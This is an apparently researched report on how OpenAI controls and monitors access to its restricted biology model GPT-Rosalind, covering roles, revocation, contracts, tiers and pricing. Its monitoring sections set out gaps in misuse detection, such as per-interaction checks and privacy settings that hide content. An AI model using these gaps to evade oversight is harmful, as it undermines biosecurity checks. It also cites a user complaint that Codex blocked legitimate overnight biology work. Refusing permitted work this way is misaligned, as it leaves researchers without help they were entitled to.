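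OpenAI expects customers to apply least-privilege access, which gives each person only the access their task requires. The usual method is role-based access control, in which an administrator creates a role for each kind of job, attaches permissions to it and assigns people to it. At a vaccine company, the protein engineer role might include access to GPT-Rosalind, while the accountant role would not. If an engineer moves to the finance department, the administrator changes their role and the engineer should lose access to the model.

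Customers also need strong identity and access management, the systems that confirm who is signing in and control what that person can open. OpenAI does not specify a standard, but a strong system usually requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to sign in. Administrator controls limit who can add users or change permissions, because a careless or dishonest administrator could undo the other protections.

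New users must receive "appropriate onboarding", which OpenAI does not define. Useful onboarding would explain what the approved project covers, which uses OpenAI forbids, and whom to tell about a lost laptop or a suspicious message.

Insider-risk controls address the risk of a dishonest employee. Passwords and identity checks cannot detect one, because the employee is who they claim to be. The organisation has to watch for suspicious behaviour instead, for example by having someone review activity logs and by giving staff a safe way to report a colleague.

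Customers must have a process for removing access when someone no longer needs it. OpenAI asks for "timely access revocation" on its request form for the research preview but sets no specific deadline.

OpenAI warns on its November help page that in ChatGPT workspaces with custom roles, a permission switched off in one role can still come from another. Someone removed from the research group could therefore keep access to GPT-Rosalind through a second group, so OpenAI tells administrators to check every role a person holds. API access has to be checked separately because the customer manages its members in another system.

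The type of account also affects what an administrator can do. Under the 13 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Service terms*, administrators of Business and Enterprise accounts may be able to remove or suspend users, but the terms mention access to user activity logs only for Enterprise. In June, OpenAI also began offering approved organisations without an Enterprise account a workspace that it manages. It did not say in the announcement whether its own staff or the customer's would remove people who leave, so an organisation using this workspace should settle that before anyone signs in.

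### How OpenAI monitors approved users

OpenAI looks for four kinds of activity: biological weaponization, malicious hacking, unauthorised access, and use that does not fit the customer's approved purpose. It lists the signals it uses and the actions it can take, but no fixed order. OpenAI says the review depends on how the customer has deployed the model and what information is available. A case might go through these steps:

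1. An automated classifier flags activity that looks dangerous.
2. OpenAI checks for other signs from the account or organisation. It does not name them, but they could include a sudden rise in use or a login from an unexpected country.
3. OpenAI considers information from the customer, such as a report of a stolen password.
4. A specialist reviews the activity if it may be high-risk and a specialist review is available.
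5. OpenAI compares the activity with the work it approved.
6. OpenAI asks the customer for an explanation, adds monitoring, narrows access, requires the customer to fix a security problem, or revokes access.

Comparing use with the approved purpose is especially important for this model because detailed questions about growing a virus, which stand out on ChatGPT, are ordinary work for virologists. A classifier based on subject alone would flag almost everyone.

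Even an accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose approved users have 10,000 conversations in a week, ten of them malicious, and the classifier catches nine of the ten but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 209 conversations, about 200 of them harmless. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has published no accuracy figures for its monitoring of GPT-Rosalind-5.5. With so many false alarms, a reviewer needs to know what each organisation does to judge which flagged conversations are malicious.

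OpenAI's phrase "where available" means that specialists may never see some flagged activity. The system card does not specify how many specialists OpenAI has, how quickly they work or how flagged activity is handled at weekends.

OpenAI also tries to monitor the customer organisation for unresolved security concerns, failure to maintain the required controls, and material changes in the approved use, how the customer deploys the model or who uses it. Most of these changes happen inside the organisation. For example, OpenAI can count accounts, but it can't tell that an account's owner has resigned unless someone reports it.

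The range of responses is sensible. If one analyst asks suspicious questions, OpenAI can narrow access while the employer investigates, and the rest of the team can keep working. If the employer conceals the problem, OpenAI can revoke the whole organisation's access. In its action plan, OpenAI presents these powers as part of what makes trusted access acceptable. But it publishes no time limits for these decisions or figures on how often it has made them.

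### What data-retention settings can hide

OpenAI needs a record of what the user asked to notice a pattern that develops over several weeks, and it normally has one. Its general services agreement lets it use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. According to its autumn 2026 guide to API data, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and for longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain users' questions, the model's answers and the classifiers' results.

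Some customers can get approval for settings that keep their content out of these logs. The guide describes several arrangements, each with an exception for images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

| Setting | Content available for monitoring over time | Review by OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Logs kept for up to 30 days, with exceptions | Possible |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Content left out of the abuse logs | No logged content to review |
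| Zero Data Retention | Content left out of the abuse logs, and stored API responses turned off | No logged content to review |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Content on storage the customer controls | Alerts only |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted content on OpenAI's systems | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Possible |

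In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety checks for customers with the strictest privacy setting examined each interaction separately, although harmful intentions often become clear only across several. An approved virologist might ask five questions that each fit a vaccine project but together suggest a different purpose, which a check of one question at a time would probably miss.

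Private Safety Processing is OpenAI's attempt to solve this. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the conversation, for instance to appeal a suspension. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with the approach of rival developer Anthropic. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers in August, so it was not generally available when the June system card came out.

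The arrangement suits a large company with a separate security team. In a small company, the person who reads an alert may also have triggered it. OpenAI's specialists could not resolve the alert on their own, because they would see the type of risk but none of the conversation.

It is unclear how much this affects GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI says that approval for the model does not by itself turn on Zero Data Retention, and that institutional applicants review data-handling options when they apply. It does not say whether sponsored developers can choose the setting. OpenAI reserves the right to notify particular customers in writing that a model is no longer eligible for these privacy settings. Under Safety Retention, it can then keep flagged content and have people review it. Safety Retention would be a reasonable minimum for GPT-Rosalind, since the model's main safeguard depends on knowing what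 approved users do.

Where customers store their data can further limit what OpenAI sees. Customers who want OpenAI to store API data in a region outside the United States generally need one of the special settings in the table. This would apply to SecureDNA, the Swiss foundation among the first sponsored developers, if it wanted its data stored in Europe. OpenAI could therefore see less of the work of foreign teams, whose institutions it may already find harder to check.

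Storing every conversation would also be risky. A biodefence team's conversations may contain an unpublished vaccine design or a description of what screening software misses, and a large store of them would be valuable to thieves or a dishonest OpenAI employee. Keeping only flagged content, for a limited time, gives investigators material to examine without storing everything.

### The contract and a published comparison

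OpenAI lists "additional contractual requirements to enhance security" as one of the four main parts of its safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but does not reproduce them in the system card. The request form for the preview refers to "services terms for the research beta" without setting them out, and the introduction to the sponsorship form includes no contract. OpenAI's general service terms have no section on GPT-Rosalind, but they do have one on beta products, which OpenAI offers "as-is" and without promising that customers' content will be secure.

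Without seeing a sponsored developer's contract, outsiders cannot tell how quickly the developer must report a stolen account, or who would pay if someone used that account to cause harm. The account rules for government customers are slightly clearer. Under an agreement that the US government approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI allows only one person to use each account and requires customers to report unauthorised access "promptly". Nothing in the agreement extends these rules to the program's sponsored developers.

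A better comparison is the addendum for Trusted Access for Biology Research, which OpenAI published in full on the application page. It covers OpenAI's mainline (general-purpose) models, so it doesn't bind developers who use GPT-Rosalind through the sponsorship program, but it shows what OpenAI was willing to require of organisations doing biology with less specialised models.

| Subject | Published rules for GPT-Rosalind | Addendum for mainline models |
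|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | An individual accountable for safety and oversight | A named lead who monitors program access and responds to insider threats |
| Changes after approval | OpenAI seeks to monitor material changes | The customer must report them; failure is a material breach |
| Security incidents | No deadline given | Notice within 24 hours |
| Suspension | OpenAI may narrow or revoke access | OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without refund |
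| Claims by third parties | Not stated | The customer covers OpenAI's costs if use of its credentials broke the terms |

The 24-hour rule is useful because it covers suspected incidents as well as proven ones, so a customer that finds a strange login can't wait until it has finished investigating to report it. But OpenAI asks for notice "within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorized access", which could mean 24 hours after the intrusion or after the customer notices it. Only the second reading is practical, since many victims discover intrusions late.

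The named lead is OpenAI's contact at the organisation and must actively oversee who uses the program, so a written policy alone does not satisfy the rule.

Customers must indemnify OpenAI, meaning cover its losses, if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the terms and an injured third party wins damages from OpenAI. This includes reasonable legal fees, and the wording appears broad enough to cover a thief's use of a stolen login. OpenAI makes an exception for government bodies that the law forbids from agreeing to this. A large drug company might have insurance for such a claim, but the claim might force a non-profit with nine employees to close.

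These terms give customers a strong reason to control access, but also a reason to conceal security failures. An organisation that reports a stolen account may lose its access without a refund and face a large claim. Concealing the theft would also breach the terms, but the organisation might hope that nobody finds out. OpenAI could encourage reporting by promising to treat organisations more leniently if they report promptly and honestly.

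Suspension at OpenAI's sole discretion has a clearer safety benefit because OpenAI can act within minutes. A contract that required proof of wrongdoing would leave a suspected attacker with access during the dispute. But a mistaken suspension could interrupt a health department's work during an outbreak if the department relied on a tool that used the model, and the addendum sets no deadline for reviewing a suspension. Developers of biodefence tools should therefore keep a fallback, such as an ordinary model or an older statistical method.

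### An employee who leaves but keeps an account

Suppose Lakeside Watch, the fictional sewage-testing non-profit in Kenya, has won sponsorship. Grace, one of its two analysts, leaves for a company that makes livestock vaccines. The engineer who manages accounts is on holiday, and nobody closes Grace's account.

Even if Grace means no harm, she might use the account to troubleshoot a virus culture for her new employer, which OpenAI has never reviewed. Or she might forget about the account, and someone who stole her password might start using it.

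| Control | Who operates it | When it acts | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing access on her last day | Lakeside Watch | Before an answer | Stop both Grace and the thief |
| Second proof of identity | Lakeside Watch | Before an answer | Probably stop the thief, but not Grace |
| Regular review of accounts | Lakeside Watch | Before later answers only | Find the forgotten account |
| Refusal by the model | OpenAI, through training | Before an answer | Stop only a request it recognises as malicious help with weaponization |
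| Classifiers and account signals | OpenAI | After an answer | Flag unusual activity |
| Comparison with approved purpose | OpenAI | After an answer | Show that virus culture does not fit sewage monitoring |
| Revocation | OpenAI or Lakeside Watch | After detection | Stop further answers |

Removing Grace's access on the last day is the control that should apply here. It takes effect before Grace can ask a question, so nobody has to judge what the question means. Lakeside Watch has to do this because OpenAI does not know that Grace has left. The engineer should also replace any API key that Grace could have copied. An API key is a secret code that software uses in place of a personal login, and closing Grace's account may not disable a key that the whole team shares.

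Regular reviews limit the damage when someone forgets to close the account of a person who has left. If Lakeside Watch checks its accounts every 90 days and people leave at random times, a forgotten account will stay open for 45 days on average. A monthly review would reduce that to about 15 days. Reviewing nine people's accounts takes a few minutes, so there is little reason to do it less often.

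If Lakeside Watch overlooks the account, OpenAI might notice that an organisation approved to study sewage is asking about growing livestock viruses. It could then ask Lakeside Watch for an explanation, learn that Grace has left and have the account closed, but Grace would already have her answer. A thief whose questions resembled the approved work would be harder to notice.

The case is harder if Grace stays at Lakeside Watch but moves to fundraising. Her login is still valid, and no departure checklist prompts the engineer to revoke her access. In a larger organisation, she might also keep access to the model through an overlapping role. Managers therefore need to report changes of duties as well as resignations.

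None of these measures offers much protection against an analyst who still needs the model for their job and decides to misuse it. Colleagues may be the best source of warning if they know what to report and trust the person who receives the report.

### Late detection and blocked work

Critics of this system can point out that OpenAI can cancel an account but cannot take back an answer.

How much late detection matters depends on how much an attacker can gain from a single answer. If an attacker needs weeks or months of questioning, as OpenAI concluded about ChatGPT agent, detection within a day would still interrupt most of the project. The interruption would hinder novices most, because each failed experiment would raise new questions. An expert stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer, and GPT-Rosalind's approved users are mostly experts. Late detection is therefore a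 weaker protection for this model than for a public one.

The case against blocking is that it harms legitimate work. In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the researcher who started the thread describes leaving Codex to work overnight before an important deadline. It stopped and displayed a biology warning. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same warning. One complaint cannot establish how often this happens, and it concerns OpenAI's ordinary service, but it shows how a block during a long task can lose the user more than a single answer.

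A reviewer at a DNA-screening company most needs the model's help when an order looks dangerous, which is also when a biological filter would be most likely to block that help. This is a good reason not to apply the public models' filters to GPT-Rosalind.

OpenAI could still run some checks before the model answers. It could ask users to prove their identity again after a long absence, or end each person's access every three months unless a manager renews it. These checks do not judge the scientific question, so they would not stop a screening tool from analysing a suspicious sequence. Either could have caught Grace's forgotten account. OpenAI may already require something similar in its unpublished terms, but it does not mention this in the system card.

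Identity checks won't help against a current insider, and detection may come too late. The best option is probably to block only clear attempts at weaponization and have people quickly review everything else that looks wrong.

### How the rules for dangerous pathogens compare

American laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens also face the risk that trusted people will misuse legitimate access. The Federal Select Agent Program requires checks on individual staff and sets rules for what happens after approval.

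An individual's approval lasts no more than three years. A laboratory needs a procedure for changing locks or access permissions when staff change, and it must notify the government immediately when it ends someone's access. Inspectors can visit without warning. If Lakeside Watch came under similar rules, it would have to report Grace's departure, and an inspector could compare its staff list with its accounts.

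The FBI's case against Bruce Ivins suggests that these safeguards have limits. In 2012 the government strengthened the rules for the most dangerous agents by requiring laboratories to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. The requirement for continued assessment reflects a weakness of any one-time check, which can't detect later changes in a person's circumstances or intentions.

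Stricter rules also cost money and take time. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the law. The number of papers and researchers grew after 2002, but the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. The large increase in biodefence funding during the same years may partly explain the rise, since money spent on new buildings does not produce papers straight away. Even so, the result is a reason not to copy the whole select agent system for a piece of software.

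The comparison is imperfect in other ways. Guards and locked doors can protect a pathogen in a building, while an approved scientist can use GPT-Rosalind from a laptop. A stolen pathogen is also more directly dangerous than advice about an experiment, so it justifies more intrusive checks. But OpenAI can record every use of its model if the customer's settings allow it, and can disable an account remotely, which gives it more control than a laboratory has over a sample that has left the building.

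OpenAI could start with the pathogen rules that are easiest to adopt, by making each user's approval expire and requiring customers to report staff departures within a day. Government background checks for every user would be much harder to arrange, especially for a program open to applicants worldwide, and could exclude small foreign teams whose governments don't offer them. Unannounced inspections would be excessive for a team that analyses sewage data. Instead, an administrator could compare the staff list with the active accounts during a short video call, to check whether the organisation is doing what it promised.

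## September to December 2026: wider access and two tiers of GPT-Rosalind

The controls OpenAI described in June applied to a research preview, a trial release for a limited group of organisations. OpenAI ended the preview on 11 September. By early November it had begun charging for the model, offered it free to some university laboratories, released a successor and split access into two tiers. OpenAI now decided both whether to admit an organisation and how much help with biology to allow it.

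### General availability and the first prices

In a September update to its June announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-Rosalind was available worldwide to eligible organisations. OpenAI had already offered the model worldwide in June. The main change was that GPT-Rosalind became a regular product, with published prices from 5 October.

In April, only Enterprise customers could apply for access to GPT-Rosalind, but by November OpenAI was also taking applications from customers with a Business agreement, which suits smaller organisations. A Business subscription does not include the model, so these customers still have to pass the review.

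The Chinese publication BioTender (2026), in *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药*, reported the prices OpenAI listed in October. API customers paid $5 per million tokens sent to the model and $25 per million it produced. Cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and can reuse, cost $0.50 per million.

These prices are low for a small team. Suppose Lakeside Watch, the fictional sewage-testing non-profit, uses the model to analyse a week of samples in 40 steps, with 50,000 tokens of input at each step. If 90% of those two million input tokens are cached, the input costs $1.90, and 60,000 tokens of output add $1.50. A year of weekly reports would cost less than $200. A DNA-screening company that used 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output on each of 100,000 suspicious orders would pay about $15,000.

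Free use therefore matters much less to a team like Lakeside Watch than permission to use the model. It mattered even less before October, because OpenAI did not count use against ordinary customers' credits during the April preview. Free use could be worth a different amount with the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which has its own rates.

Because customers pay by the token, efficiency also matters to them. OpenAI's product page advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench, the test of long biological analyses. The figure closely matches the June results, in which accuracy rose slightly and token use fell by 31%, which together work out to a gain of about 53%. It does not mean that the model gets 53.7% more answers right. A customer would save money on each analysis but would still have to check the answers.

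### The Rosalind Academic Plan

Ten days after the prices took effect, OpenAI introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan for university scientists. *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, which OpenAI published on 15 October, describes it as "sponsored access" for eligible laboratories. Sina Finance (2026) reported that the plan provides up to 30 free Business Standard seats for 12 months, with no API access in its first phase.

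The plan is for laboratories at American universities. The principal investigator (the scientist who runs the laboratory) or a designated lead must apply. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement, OpenAI tells the laboratory to request access through that agreement instead. The plan therefore mainly helps laboratories whose universities have not bought Enterprise, OpenAI's most expensive package. This is the group that complained on OpenAI's forum about being excluded.

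The plan helps only some researchers. The American doctoral student who wanted individual checks can now get access, but only if the head of the laboratory applies and OpenAI approves. The virologist in Taiwan cannot use the plan. Scientists abroad still need an institution with an agreement, or a biodefence project that OpenAI will sponsor.

The head of the laboratory also controls who uses the seats. That person usually knows what each student is working on, and so can judge better than OpenAI whether someone needs the model. But students and visitors come and go, and a laboratory seldom has its own security staff. OpenAI warns that its Enterprise security and privacy arrangements do not automatically apply to the plan. A laboratory with unpublished data on a pathogen would need to check the plan's terms before uploading anything.

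Scientists without API access can use GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT and Codex but cannot connect it to their own software. This suits a student who wants help analysing sequences, but a university team building an automated outbreak detector would need another option.

### GPT-Rosalind-6 and its new tests

On 30 October, OpenAI published the system card addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, which the help page lists as GPT-6 Rosalind Research. The addendum keeps the four June tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It removes the two June design tests, on protein binding and DNA, from its biology tests and adds four new ones.

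| New test | What its name refers to |
|---|---|
| AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | The protein shell of a small virus that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells, and whether the shell can still enclose its DNA |
| SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | A human enzyme that helps to control cell growth |
| Coronavirus-ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | The protein on human cells to which the COVID-19 virus attaches |
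| Phage-plasmid Co-evolution | Viruses that infect bacteria, and the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry |

Judging by these names, OpenAI has moved towards testing whether the model can predict what a protein or virus will do. Such tests are more relevant to the Critical threshold, which concerns help with creating new threats, than questions about failed laboratory procedures are. The coronavirus test is the closest to OpenAI's fears, because predicting which coronaviruses can enter human cells could help someone start a pandemic as well as watch for one.

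Two of the tests involve viruses not known to make people ill. These stand-ins let researchers measure a worrying skill without producing dangerous results, but a model that does well on a harmless virus may do worse on a harmful one.

The June scores on the design tests were the best published evidence that the model was not close to Critical. Repeating those tests instead of replacing them would have shown whether the new model had come closer.

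The addendum also has sections on cybersecurity and on AI's ability to improve itself. In June, OpenAI left out results outside biology because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was comparable to GPT-5.5 in other fields.

### The Research and Discovery tiers

On 10 October, before OpenAI had explained the name "Discovery", the technology site TestingCatalog noticed a model called gpt-rosalind-discovery on OpenAI's price page and asked whether it was meant for drug discovery. BioTender found that it cost the same as the Research version and warned that its name and price were not enough to show what it did.

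The help page later described Discovery as the more restricted of two tiers. OpenAI decides which tier an organisation qualifies for based on its application.

| | Research | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-6 Rosalind Research and GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research | Rosalind 5.5, with safeguards specific to the tier |
| Work | "Frontier biological work" | Reviewing literature, analysing data, writing code, interpreting protocols and planning experiments |
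| Monitoring | Less strict than for Discovery | Stricter than for Research |
| How to qualify | Research approval; Discovery customers need a further review | Discovery approval |

Both tiers offer a version of Rosalind 5.5, so a Discovery customer gets the existing model with tighter safeguards. On the help page, OpenAI does not describe those safeguards or say whether they include real-time blocking, which it left out for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June. It also does not define "frontier". Whether work counts as frontier may depend more on the subject than on the task, since a scientist can plan an experiment on yeast or on a pandemic virus.

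The Discovery list omits troubleshooting failed laboratory work, a dual-use form of help that OpenAI includes in its general description of GPT-Rosalind. If OpenAI left it out on purpose, the line between the tiers is in a sensible place. However, a Discovery customer cannot be sure the omission was deliberate, because interpreting a protocol and finding the mistake in it are nearly the same activity.

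Dividing access this way reduces the harm a mistaken approval could do. Most life sciences work does not require detailed advice on growing viruses, so OpenAI can admit a company that analyses tumour samples without giving it that advice.

The monitoring arrangement is harder to assess. OpenAI monitors Discovery customers, who get the safer version, more closely than Research customers, who get the more capable one. This may compensate for the lighter review of Discovery customers, and strict monitoring of Research customers would produce many false alarms. But a dishonest employee at a Research organisation could learn more than one at a Discovery organisation and would face less scrutiny. The tiers reduce the risk from organisations that OpenAI only partly trusts, but do little about insiders at those it trusts most.

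They are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in September that all eligible organisations would "continue to get access to the latest Rosalind models" as it released them. By November, it was offering GPT-6 Rosalind Research only to a limited set of approved Research organisations. A Discovery customer that had counted on automatic upgrades would have to pass another review, whose criteria OpenAI does not list on the help page. The restriction is reasonable for a stronger biology model, but OpenAI should have corrected the promise.

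### Applying for the model and switching it on

Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement apply online. OpenAI sets out the process as follows:

1. A verified member of the organisation signs in and opens the request. This person must have authority to represent the organisation but need not be one of its administrators.
2. The applicant selects the organisation and completes the required checks on it.
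3. The applicant describes the research and intended use, and reviews the options for handling data.
4. The applicant submits the form and can follow its progress on a tracking page.
5. After OpenAI's reviews, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms, acknowledges the prices and authorises activation for the correct organisation.
6. Once activation is complete, the organisation adds the approved users and gives them permission to use the model.

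The fifth step is a useful safeguard because a scientist can start the application alone, but someone responsible for the organisation's account must agree before anyone uses the model. That person then knows that the organisation has a restricted biology model to look after. In a very small organisation, the same person might do both, and the second approval would add no protection.

Approval is also narrower than applicants might expect. For example, a vaccine company with Discovery approval for ChatGPT might want its own software to use GPT-6 Rosalind Research. It would need Research approval, separate approval for the API, and approval for that model. It would then have to add each programmer to the right API organisation, since permission in ChatGPT does not carry over to the API. A university's approval does not extend to everyone with a university email address.

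In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research began with a two-week preview for administrators, during which it was off unless they enabled it for approved users. OpenAI also tells these administrators to keep Rosalind off in the default role and turn it on only in a role for approved people, so new employees should not get access by accident.

These layers make access slower to arrange, and they seem to cause confusion, since OpenAI has a list of things to check when an approved user can't find the model. But they also make it less likely that one careless click will open the model to a whole company. That protection is worth the delay and confusion in a program that depends on controlling who has access.

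### Three routes compared

The table leaves out government partners, who have a separate form. "Unpublished" marks details that OpenAI has not announced for sponsored developers.

| | Institutional access | Academic Plan | Rosalind Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Approved organisations worldwide with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Approved laboratories at US universities | Selected developers worldwide, including universities, non-profits and smaller companies |
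| Purpose | Beneficial life-sciences research | Academic life-sciences research | Defence against biological threats |
| Cost to the user | Published prices since 5 October | Up to 30 free seats for 12 months | Free use; limit unpublished |
| API | Separate approval; internal work only | Not included | Included; rules on outside users unpublished |
| Model | Research or Discovery, as OpenAI decides | GPT-Rosalind; the help page gives no tier | GPT-Rosalind; tier unpublished |
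| Verification | Checks on the organisation, then acceptance by an owner or administrator | Separate process led by the head of the laboratory | Review of the project and organisation, business verification and compliance screening |

Some teams could use more than one route. An American university laboratory that studies influenza could use the free academic seats for everyday analysis. If it wanted to build a forecasting tool around the API, it could also propose that tool to Rosalind Biodefense. The laboratory would know how many seats it had and when they expired, but the sponsorship would depend on what OpenAI offered that team.

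Institutional applicants also receive a decision notice, which OpenAI does not promise to every team that asks for sponsorship. A small company with a few hundred dollars to spend might reasonably prefer to pay rather than ask for sponsorship.

### Can sponsored developers build tools for other people?

OpenAI's API rules appear to forbid some of what Rosalind Biodefense is meant to support. In May, OpenAI offered the program to trusted developers, and its application form invites teams with an existing application that could "benefit from GPT‑Rosalind API access". In December, the company still described the program as support for people "building defensive applications". Most defensive applications are built for others to use, such as health departments or companies that make DNA.

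OpenAI's help page, however, limits the API to approved internal tools, workflows and applications, and excludes "customer-facing products or external commercial applications" for now. A second rule, which covers both tiers, bars customers from giving outsiders access to the model through a product, API, agent or service. Offering outsiders a free tool would probably still break the second rule, which restricts who can reach the model and contains no condition about payment.

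OpenAI does not mention Rosalind Biodefense on that page or give an exception for sponsored developers. How much the rule would restrict them depends on how their tools work.

| Arrangement | Who can reach the model | Likely result under the published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lakeside Watch analyses sewage data and sends a health department its weekly report | The team's staff | Allowed |
| A developer uses the model to improve a database of dangerous genes, then distributes the database | The developer's staff | Allowed |
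| An expert at a screening company uses the model to assess a suspicious order and writes to the customer | The company's staff | Probably allowed |
| Screening software automatically sends each customer's order to the model and returns its assessment | Customers, through the software | Probably forbidden |
| Health officials question the model through Lakeside Watch's website | People outside the team | Forbidden |

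The two sets of statements are compatible if sponsored developers use GPT-Rosalind to make their tools but do not build it into them. That would still allow valuable work, but the offer would be much smaller than it seemed in May, when Fourth Eon planned to test the model in its screening systems. A screening company that handles thousands of orders cannot easily have an employee submit each one to the model by hand.

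OpenAI may instead have given sponsored developers an exception in their contracts, which it has not published. This seems more likely for at least some of them, because OpenAI would have little reason to sponsor a product and then forbid its release. OpenAI wrote the help page for ordinary customers and academic laboratories, so it could have left out the exception by mistake. A new applicant can't rely on that guess, and a team could spend months on a tool before learning that nobody outside the team may use it.

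The rule has a good safety justification. If hundreds of people OpenAI has not vetted send questions through one developer's software, OpenAI may be unable to tell which of them is behaving suspiciously. Even a tool that accepts only DNA sequences could help an attacker, who might submit slightly different versions of a dangerous gene until one passed.

OpenAI could address much of this with a narrow exception for screening tools that accept orders only from customers the developer has identified, limit repeated submissions of similar sequences, and show the model's detailed reasoning only to the developer's reviewers. Customers would learn whether their order had passed but could not ask the model other questions.

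Sponsored developers also need to know their tier. Discovery would probably suit Lakeside Watch, which analyses data and writes code. A company assessing a gene that resembles part of a toxin might need Research, because Discovery's safeguards could block the explanation. OpenAI chose its first sponsored developers months before it announced the tiers and has not said where it placed them. A team preparing an application now should ask OpenAI which tier it would receive and get written permission for outside users before building anything that depends on them.
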